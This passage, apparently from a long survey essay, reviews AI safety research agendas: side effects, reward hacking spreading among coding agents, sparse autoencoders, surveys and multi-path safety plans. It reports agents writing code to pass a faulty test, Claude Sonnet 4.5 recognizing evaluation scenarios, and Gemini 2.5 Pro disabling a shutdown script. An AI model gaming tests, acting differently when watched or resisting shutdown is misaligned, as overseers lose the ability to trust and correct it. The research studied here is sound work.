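The first two arise because the designer has given the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the designer can recognize good behavior but lacks the resources to check for it often enough. The last two can arise even with the right objective, if the robot takes dangerous actions while learning or learns from unsuitable data.

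Side effects attracted a burst of work. One approach is to penalize a robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing anything. It is better to compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, though doing nothing can also be harmful, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing a standard measure of an agent's influence. By that measure, a button that cuts off power to a million homes counts as only one bit of influence, because the agent can only press it or not.

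Researchers built small simulated worlds to test such ideas, and papers such as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposed new penalties and rewards. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reported some practical progress but pointed out that an agent would have to understand the value of everything around it. The same year, Hendrycks and colleagues put the topic under "unintended consequences" and gave it their lowest rating for tractability.

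Language models then changed the problem. A model trained on a large share of human writing has plenty of information about vases and why people dislike broken ones. The remaining risk is that it acts carelessly anyway, for example by deleting files it should have left alone. People who study this now usually describe it as agents exceeding their instructions, and rarely use the penalties from 2016 to 2020.

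Safe exploration stopped being treated as a separate problem even sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a test of it only as one way to teach systems to respect constraints. Language models mostly train on text and in isolated software environments, where a bad experiment does little damage as long as the isolation holds, but robots still have to learn near physical hazards such as electrical outlets.

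Research on scalable oversight grew, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) made it the basis of a narrower agenda, in which a system learns what users want from their feedback and uses that to train an agent. Developers now routinely train language models on human preferences. Since 2016, the main worry has shifted from whether people would have time to judge everything to whether they can judge the work of a system that knows more than they do.

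Hendrycks and colleagues split distributional shift into research on rare events, anomaly detection, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For language models, the usual question is whether good behavior in training and testing will continue in situations that neither covered.

The original list is still in use. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains AI safety with the same five problems and the same robot example, and the 2025 paper on uniting AI safety and ethics, discussed earlier, also uses them. This is good evidence that the list was influential, but not that it was well chosen. Five problems with memorable names and a robot example are easy to teach, whether or not they cover the most important dangers. The authors' later careers may also have helped, since Dario Amodei became the head of Anthropic and Christiano founded ARC. Two of the five problems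 faded largely because AI developed in a direction that few people expected in 2016.

### Reward hacking among agents

Reward hacking is the clearest case of a problem from 2016 that is still unsolved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents to test whether they learn to cheat from one another. Each agent had to write a program that would pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that correct code always failed. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

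In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this was not enough to prevent more cheating. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least before a cheat had been accepted. When one teammate cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

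The results depended heavily on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In a network of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. The study therefore shows that cheating can spread quickly between agents, but not how often it does in ordinary use.

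The term "reward hacking" has also changed meaning. Amodei and colleagues used it for a system that exploits a flaw in the objective its designer wrote. Vaid's agents had already been trained and learned nothing permanent from the task. They may have treated the accepted cheat as permission, or copied code that worked. A better reward function might stop the robot from hiding its messes but still not stop an agent from following a bad example.

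These experiments also involve more than one of the five problems. The reviewer was a form of oversight, and it did its own job almost perfectly. Moving a model from solo work to a team is a kind of distributional shift, because a model that passes its tests alone may fail in a team. A broad list can identify a problem years early without getting anyone to work on it. Critch and Krueger listed interactions between several AI systems in 2020, but according to Vaid, researchers took up conformity and collusion among agents as the use of agent teams rose sharply in 2026.

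### A portfolio of assumptions

In 2017, when most of these agendas were new or still to come, the safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that the field should deliberately support approaches that rest on different assumptions. She was mainly concerned with how much future AI would resemble current AI. If it is similar, experiments on current systems should teach researchers a lot, but otherwise they need theory or entirely new designs. She also distinguished approaches by how abstract they are, whether designers write rules directly or have systems learn them from data, and whether they treat an AI as one unit or as many parts.

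She valued MIRI's research for this reason: it was controversial, but it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. The same reasoning could favor different methods for different problems. She thought side effects needed more abstract work, to define what a side effect is, and reward hacking needed more experiments. Researchers have since run many experiments on reward hacking.

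A portfolio can help even when one assumption is more likely than the other. Suppose there is a 70% chance that future AI will resemble current AI, and each of ten teams has to assume either that it will or that it won't. A team with the right assumption has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, and a team with the wrong one has no chance. If all ten teams make the more likely assumption, the chance that at least one succeeds is 62%. If three of them make the other assumption, it rises to 70%.

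The opposing view is that a field without the right concepts gains little from many shallow attempts. Soares and Fallenstein's chess analogy supports this view, since a hundred clever chess machines built on Poe's understanding would probably all have failed. In its 2024 update, MIRI similarly complained that most work in the field addresses topics other than the core difficulties or assumes them away.

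In the example, this view means that each team's chance of success is far below 20%. At 1%, ten teams working on the likelier assumption have a 6.7% chance of at least one success, compared with 5.6% for the seven-to-three split. At such low odds, teams rarely duplicate one another's successes, so the field does best to put them all on the likelier assumption. Doubling each team's chance to 2% would raise the field's chance to 12.8%, far more than any rearrangement of the teams could achieve. Better concepts would be worth a long delay if they could double each team's chance.

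But someone has to find those concepts. MIRI tried three research programs between 2013 and 2020 and did not think any had succeeded well enough. Theorists can be wrong about which concepts are missing, so there is a case for a portfolio even among them. The two views ultimately disagree about how likely a typical attempt is to succeed, and the field can't estimate that because it has no agreed measure of progress.

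The history of these agendas can't settle whether breadth or depth works better either. It covers only what people funded and wrote down, so the theories and experiments that never got money are missing. We can't tell from MIRI's disappointing results whether another team of theorists would have done better, or from the success of the five problems what a different five would have produced. Krakovna suggested that funders might screen proposals for quality and then choose among the good ones by lottery, to keep the field diverse. A lottery would also have created a fair comparison, because the researchers who lost would have been just as promising, on average, as those who won.

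## What happened when interpretability researchers concentrated on one method?

In the December 2025 post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it had cut back its research on a tool called the sparse autoencoder, after spending much of 2024 on it, and changed how it chooses projects. Research groups rarely publish their reasons for giving up a favored method. This was a case of depth within a single approach to AI safety, with many interpretability researchers committing to the same method.

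### Reading a network's internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer to predict the next word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how the model uses them. They learn little from studying the numbers one at a time, because a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts.

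A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer of a model stores more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own pattern across those numbers. A layer with only two numbers could store three concepts as the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one concept is active at a time, an activation of (−1, 1.74) must come from the second concept at double strength. If all three are equally active at once, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at any moment.

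A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo superposition. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation x into a list z of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, holds a dictionary with one pattern per feature, and adds up the active patterns to produce a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

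The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for using features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of fairly typical size, with 73,728 features for a layer of 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 of those features were active at a time.

Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Early studies of small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

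### Why so many people worked on it

Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) described superposition as the obstacle the company's researchers had to overcome before they could build on anything else. A tool that translated any activation into readable concepts would make many other interpretability tasks far easier. Researchers soon scaled sparse autoencoders from toy models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and the method still worked.

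Sparse autoencoders were easy to compare. Researchers could measure how closely each one reconstructed the original activations with a given number of active features, so they could show when a new design scored better.

Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, part of the 2025 field review, lists 14 headings whose paper counts total 202. Sparse coding, the method discussed here, has the most papers with 44, compared with 33 for reverse engineering and 11 for lie detection. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people worked on the method. These figures are rough, and they measure attention to the method better than enthusiasm for it, because several of the 44 papers criticize it.

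### Better scores, little evidence of usefulness

The DeepMind team invented several designs that improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but looking back, they felt they had learned little in their first six months about whether autoencoders could make a model understandable. A perfect reconstruction would have been very informative, but nobody expected one. They didn't know how much error was acceptable, or what anyone could do with a somewhat smaller error.

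Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues eventually tried a practical task, which they reported in March 2025. They tried to detect whether a user's request to the model Gemma 2 9B was harmful, even when the user had disguised it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations with weights learned from labeled examples. The team expected a probe built from a few autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

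They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it well and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

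Another test showed that the autoencoders were losing useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction can therefore be good enough for ordinary prompts but lack information a safety monitor needs for unusual ones.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team fixed the flaw, which probably improved the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also uncover such flaws.

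It is hard to generalize from one task. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, and Smith and colleagues later doubted that even an ideal autoencoder would have performed best. They said these results alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had gotten similarly poor results when using autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. The team concluded that the field had probably over-invested in the method, and moved most of their effort elsewhere.

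### A model that recognized its tests

DeepMind's favorite example of the alternative comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to act unethically, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The model never misbehaved, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, it remarked more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test. The result might have shown only that the model behaves well when it thinks it is being tested.

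Anthropic's researchers tried to suppress this evaluation awareness by steering, which means adding a pattern to a model's activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. They got four patterns from pairs of short prompts. For one pair, they recorded the model's activations on a statement that the assistant is being tested, then subtracted its activations on a statement that the assistant is talking with a user. Ten more patterns came from sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content."

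Subtracting any of the 14 patterns made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Some subtractions also made it misbehave, with most rates between 0 and 5% of scenarios and the highest at 8–9%. Ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehavior, so the effect wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering. On a separate test involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 still never misbehaved, which suggests its improvement was partly real.

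DeepMind's team point out that the best steering method used a pattern from a single pair of prompts, and that autoencoders did not beat it despite the enormous effort put into them. The team had expected autoencoders to make this kind of steering easier.

Anthropic's experiments were not designed to compare the two methods, and the researchers did not match the strength of the two kinds of pattern, so the results support only a limited conclusion. In a second test using simulated audits, one pattern of each kind stood out for causing several types of bad behavior. Autoencoders had also helped show where to look, since features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity on the misalignment tests had risen most during training. Even so, a method that takes two sentences to set up did about as well at steering as one that dozens of researchers had worked on.

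### Starting from the problem

The DeepMind team now starts with a long-term goal, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a proxy task, something measurable that researchers can do today to stand in for a goal they can't yet test. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently under evaluation, the proxy task might be to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model. If success on the task wouldn't convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the goal, they look for another.

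The researchers then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop new ones only when those fail. In one project, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it had also been told to finish a set of math problems. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

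Projects can also start from curiosity, but with a time limit. The team aim to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. They then look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found. If there isn't one, they recommend at most one extension, also with a time limit.

The team used to look for problems that its one method could solve, but now each project has one problem and can use any method. Starting with the methods that take the least effort adds little work, like the shallow first passes in Korf's search. The time limit is riskier because some research produces nothing until researchers have put in a minimum amount of effort. The team members accept that work such as designing new kinds of network needs longer, but they think researchers more often persist too long than give up too soon.

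### When a proxy goes wrong

A proxy task can mislead researchers just as reconstruction error did. DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now." The detector could get a perfect score on a test full of such admissions and still miss every lie by a model that doesn't write them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it.

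The Sonnet 4.5 experiments could easily have gone wrong in this way. Several patterns completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not bring out any misbehavior, so a team that judged itself by those mentions would have declared success too early. Searching for whichever pattern caused the most misbehavior would have been worse, because the team would have been producing the misbehavior it was trying to measure.

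Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did this work, is wary of proxy tasks for this reason. He finds them useful for checking final results but not for guiding the research. By his account, the project began when someone wondered what steering the model toward thinking it was in real use would do, so DeepMind's best example of pragmatic research did not come from DeepMind's procedure. Another project from his group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is before finding a pattern that seemed to represent it. The DeepMind team reply that Lindsey's group can explore freely because its members have unusually good judgment and are among the first to look inside each new model, where there is a lot to find.

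One reader of the DeepMind post objected more broadly that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories before they existed, least of all if the work had to prove useful within ten years. The team agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity. They think too many already do, because such work is more enjoyable, but they offer no data for this.

Some of the best results from autoencoders came from curiosity-driven research. Two researchers supervised by DeepMind were studying why models make up facts when they came across features that seemed to respond to whether the model had information about a person or thing. By strengthening or weakening these features, they could make a model invent answers about unknown people or refuse easy questions about famous ones. Autoencoders also helped researchers discover a hidden goal that their colleagues had trained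 into a model, although some of the successful strategies were little more than an advanced text search.

### The case for complete understanding

DeepMind's team originally hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should not abandon that goal. He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugging tool can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Future AI may also be very different from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail.

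Gao also argues that ambitious work can get feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activity with what their explanation of it predicts, then check whether the model still performs as well. They can also disable everything outside the circuit (the group of components thought to produce a behavior) and see whether the behavior remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He thinks the field should reward papers for passing harder tests rather than for impressive-looking results on easy ones.

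As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with a well-known 2022 study that explained a simple behavior using more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 separate channels. His team can now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models trained to have few connections, so the method doesn't yet explain models that people use. Gao hopes it could lead to a fully understood equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, which would help researchers understand larger models.

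In a reply to Gao's essay, one critic questioned whether complete understanding is possible even in principle. The critic argued that to be certain of one answer about a model, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could change it. If Gao would settle for more reliable answers, the critic saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

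Another reader defended Gao by pointing to a limit of pragmatic methods. If developers use a lie detector to decide which models to keep, they may end up selecting for models whose lies it can't detect. Someone who understood why the detector had failed could correct the cause. This is a good reason to continue some ambitious work even if it is unlikely to succeed soon, since it could help when simpler monitoring fails. DeepMind's team also describe reverse engineering as one bet among several and do not say it should stop, so the disagreement is mainly about what additional researchers should work on.

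### Results from 2026

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that scores well has found real concepts. They made artificial activations by packing 3,200 known features into 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as they seem to be in real models. All four leading designs achieved a respectable-looking score, accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, and the best found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. This is a serious weakness for safety researchers, who may be looking for something a model does very rarely, such as planning to deceive its users.

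Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, but held parts of some autoencoders at or near random values. If the usual scores measure real learning, these autoencoders should have scored much worse than the fully trained ones.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well the features can be explained | 0.90 | 0.87 |
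| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to a model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The results show that an autoencoder could get close to the usual scores without learning much, though they don't prove that trained autoencoders learn nothing. They also extend DeepMind's complaint about reconstruction error to measures that sound more practical. The last two rows of the table are tasks, yet the scores barely differ between a trained dictionary and a partly random one.

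*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (October 2026), reviewed 138 studies and gave advice close to DeepMind's. It recommended that researchers begin with an ordinary probe if they know what they want to detect, and try direct steering if they want to change a model's behavior. It found autoencoders more attractive for discovering something unexpected or asking many questions with the same set of features. In one benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, direct steering scored 84.5 and steering with autoencoders scored 42.3. Part of that gap may exist because the two methods acted on different layers.

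Anthropic also continued to use the method for discovery. *Section 4b*, a page of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a system that sampled transcripts from the model's training and selected those in which features for deception, reward hacking or distress were unusually active. The system then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for concerning behavior. Such a tool can be useful even if its dictionary of features is incomplete or imperfect, as long as it finds some problems that people would otherwise have missed.

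So far, the evidence favors DeepMind's view that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploration but didn't justify so much of the field's effort. The evidence is much less relevant to Gao's goal, because his circuits come from a different method. The random baselines even support his complaint that the field has accepted tests that are too easy.

### The same pattern in adversarial images

Research on adversarial examples had an earlier version of this problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail, such as a photograph of a cat with faint noise that makes a classifier label it a toaster. Much of the research adopted one precise rule for what the attacker may do, which is to change each pixel by no more than a small amount ε:

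|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, a pixel with a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. This limit let researchers compare defenses fairly and, for some models, even prove that no permitted change would alter the model's answer.

Real attackers don't have to limit each pixel's change to 8. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a website's filter can crop it, tilt it or put a thick border around it, as long as people can still tell what it shows. Each of these edits can change many pixels by far more than 8, so a defense that works perfectly within the limit may not stop any of them.

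In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security to describe at least one convincing situation, preferably from the real world, in which an attacker would be bound by them. Researchers could still use precise rules, but Gilmer and colleagues considered a rough outline of such a situation the bare minimum. DeepMind's question about the long-term goal is the equivalent test for interpretability. Reconstruction error fails it because the team could not name a goal that a lower error would bring closer.

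## What do today's broad surveys and multi-path plans add to AI safety?

The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, one of several recent surveys of the whole field, estimated that 50 to 100 people worked on sparse autoencoders. These surveys help newcomers learn what the field covers and give funders a rough idea of where effort is going. They are less useful for deciding what to do if an approach fails, and some writers now want safety plans to include several paths to success.

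### Two hours per entry

The shallow review covers about 800 papers, posts and other links, mostly from the year ending in November 2025, and sorts them into about 70 agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the reviewers gathered 3,300 candidate links, used a language model to filter out irrelevant ones, and went through the rest by hand. They spent only about two hours on each entry. They then asked ten friends to read the draft and 50 safety researchers to check the parts they knew best.

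The 2024 edition had about 300 links. The reviewers think the field grows by around 20% a year, which would add only about 60 links, so most of the increase probably comes from a more thorough search.

The number of outputs and the estimated number of full-time staff vary widely between agendas, and they don't vary together.

| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking current models to see how they fail | 57 | 100 or more |
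| AI control | 22 | 5–50 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 | 10–100 |
| Safeguards that block harmful requests and outputs | 6 | 100 or more |
| A mathematical theory of agents and learning | 6 | 3 |
| Safety for AI that works like a brain | 6 | 1–5 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 |

Safeguards have the same number of outputs as a theoretical agenda with three people, perhaps because engineers who build safeguards for companies have little reason to publish. Output counts are therefore a poor measure of how many people work on each agenda. The staff estimates are not much better. The estimate for AI control is between 5 and 50 people, which is too wide a range for a funder to judge whether the area is neglected.

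The reviewers say they try to include early-stage ideas but mostly capture "legible work on legible problems," meaning work that people can already write papers about. A problem missing from the review may be neglected, or people may be working on it but not yet able to describe it well. The review also leaves out most work on misuse, policy and society's ability to cope with failures.

Some entries may contain errors that only specialists would notice. A reader who worked on one of the listed agendas reported that its entry linked correctly to three outputs but gave them invented titles. It also listed a critique that didn't seem to exist, with a placeholder for a link, and the reader suspected that a language model had written the entry. The reviewers say they wrote the text themselves and used models only for simple tasks, which they checked closely. One bad entry doesn't discredit the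 other 70 or so, but few readers could catch such a mistake in the entry for an agenda with only three people.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analyzed the titles and abstracts of 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,770 on AI ethics. Unlike the shallow review, they left out blog posts. They found that ethics researchers had concentrated on injustice and present harms and safety researchers on anticipated risks, but that both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. A survey of safety work alone would miss that overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software to group the papers by topic, but still had to code them by hand to compare particular risks and remedies. The shallow reviewers also tried automatic grouping but found it didn't work very well.

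### What a hundred experts can agree on

Another way to survey a field is to ask its members what matters. *Strengthening global AI safety*, by officials of Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a 2025 conference where more than 100 experts from 11 countries set out shared research priorities. The organizers repeated the exercise in May 2026 and produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

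The 2025 document covered three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 version adds societal resilience, which includes reporting incidents, patching critical software quickly, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Casper and colleagues added this area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They also give more attention to AI agents, to models that anyone can download and modify, and to systems that can tell when someone is testing them.

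The document doesn't rank its priorities. It started from existing reports and was revised until it reflected broad agreement, a process better suited to finding common ground than to backing unusual bets. It does identify areas where more research is not the main need. For sexual abuse images, for example, the science is fairly mature, and the difficulty is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

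Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of distinction into a method in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted the open problems into three types. Some exist because scientists disagree, some because AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and some because people haven't put agreed methods into practice. They also named who should act on each problem, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies. Funders can use this to avoid paying for research on a problem that needs enforcement.

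They warn against counting the problems in each area, because a short list may mean that researchers don't yet understand the area well enough to identify its problems. The shallow review has the same difficulty with legible work. Broad surveys are therefore least reliable in poorly understood areas, where a young field needs them most.

Agreement between the surveys is also weaker evidence than it looks. At least five people, including Casper, contributed to both the 2026 Singapore document and the risk management survey, and the Singapore document drew on earlier lists of priorities. A problem that one survey overlooks could therefore easily be missing from another.

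### Ranking 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) ranked research areas by promise. They invited 515 researchers to rate areas they knew from a list of 105, and 53 took part. For importance, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's promise score is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

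Forecasting which abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first with a score of 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25), but only three people rated its importance. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have dropped to third. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to rank. Detecting hidden capabilities ranked sixth with 18.59, a more dependable result because 16 people rated it.

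The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the exact order. Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm, and traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. But this is partly because the tractability question favors work that can show results within two years. Controlling access to AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues list important but less tractable areas like this one separately and recommend larger, longer programs for them.

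The security company Irregular found a similar split when it ranked priorities in *Introducing AI Security Priorities*. The most cost-effective work was shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response, while many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out. Ranking by promise makes sense for someone with $10 million to spend. If the whole field did it, the result would be a streetlight effect, with researchers working on easier problems and putting off the hardest security problems.

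### Do funders follow the surveys?

There is little evidence so far that these surveys redirect much money. In 2025, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on technical safety research. It drew up the list of research areas with its own technical advisers. Its call for proposals closed in April, a month before O'Brien and colleagues published their ranking, so the ranking can't have shaped it. If anything, the call influenced the surveys, since the shallow reviewers name it among other efforts to map the field.

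The UK's AI Security Institute also works from its own list, *Our priority research areas*, which sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and to design systems that don't try. In February 2026, the institute's Alignment Project awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, from a fund of about £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

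Research on groups of interacting AI agents is the most plausible example of a survey's influence. Every such area in the expert survey ranked in the top 30. A year later, five funders offered grants of up to $1 million for this work in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. But in the call, the funders instead credit three more focused papers, on networks of AI systems, secure agreements between agents, and the ways groups of agents can fail, all from organizations behind the call. The survey may still have encouraged the funders, but they had already written their own case for the subject.

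A survey could still help a funder with no technical staff or a researcher choosing a first project. The shallow review also records agendas that have become inactive, which could save someone from repeating them. Nobody seems to have measured how many people change direction after reading one of these surveys.

### Eight things that have to go right

Surveys describe what a field is doing, but not how the pieces would add up to safety. Krakovna argued in 2017 that the field should hold a portfolio of assumptions. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, the writer Michael Dickens argues that an AI company's own plan should also be broad enough to keep working when some of its assumptions fail.

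His main example is Google's plan, which he considered the best from any leading AI company. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind would prevent severe harm from AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks. They focus on misuse and on misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Because such AI might arrive by 2030, they favor protections that engineers can quickly add to current training methods.

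Dickens lists eight conditions that he thinks the plan needs.

| Part of the plan | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Work out protections as stronger systems appear | 1. AI improves without unexpectedly large jumps. |
| | 2. There is enough time to respond. |
| Tighten protections when systems become dangerous | 3. Somebody can tell which level of capability is dangerous. |
| | 4. Tests bring out dangerous capabilities that exist. |
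| Use AI to help align more powerful AI | 5. The helper is aligned, or people can spot that it isn't, or it doesn't need to be. |
| | 6. Google devotes enough computing power to alignment. |
| | 7. AI good enough to help is not itself an existential threat. |
| | 8. AI short of superintelligence can solve alignment. |

If each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, all eight hold with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the probability could be anywhere from 20%, if no two conditions ever fail together, to 90%, if all eight always fail together.

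The list of conditions may also be too long. Shah and colleagues say they rely on AI improving without large jumps, but that their approach is not mainly aimed at building an AI that does safety research. If the plan needed only the first four conditions, it would have a 66% chance of working. But they expect to use AI to supervise systems that people can't judge unaided, so the plan still depends partly on the fifth condition.

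### The arithmetic of several paths

Dickens proposes combining actions that depend on different conditions, so that one can work where another fails. With three separate plans of eight conditions each, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.9⁸)³ = 0.82

The plans might not be completely separate. If all three depend on the same two conditions, for example that AI improves gradually and that there is time to respond, those two have to hold before any plan can work:

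0.9² × [1 − (1 − 0.9⁶)³] = 0.73

Writing more plans can't raise this above 81%, the chance that both shared conditions hold.

Dividing the same staff among three plans may also make each plan worse. If it lowers the chance of each condition being met from 90% to 80%, the advantage disappears.

| Arrangement | Each condition at 90% | Each condition at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | 43% | 17% |
| Three separate plans | 82% | 42% |
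| Three plans that share two conditions | 73% | 38% |
| One plan with a backup for every condition | 92% | 72% |

The fair comparison is between the 43% for one well-staffed plan and the 80% column for the alternatives. Three separate plans do slightly worse than one, and three overlapping plans do clearly worse. Splitting the staff would do more damage if some steps needed a minimum effort that a third of the staff couldn't provide. But splitting Google's staff wouldn't lower the chance of conditions that don't depend on effort, such as whether alignment is the kind of problem that AI short of superintelligence can solve.

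The last row of the table shows breadth within a single plan, where each condition has an independent backup that is equally likely to work. Both fail only 1% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. This takes 16 pieces of work, compared with 24 for three complete plans. Dickens would also like breadth inside each part of a plan, and he praises the fifth condition because it can hold in three different ways. But he thinks breadth matters most at the root, where the plans first divide.

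AI safety needs both backups within a plan and alternative plans, because some of the conditions a plan depends on can't be backed up within it. A company that doubts its tests for dangerous capabilities can ask an outside group to run different ones. But if its plan depends on AI improving gradually, it can't add a second way to make that happen. To prepare for a sudden jump, it needs a different plan, such as an agreement to stop development before the jump occurs.

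### Planning for four political futures

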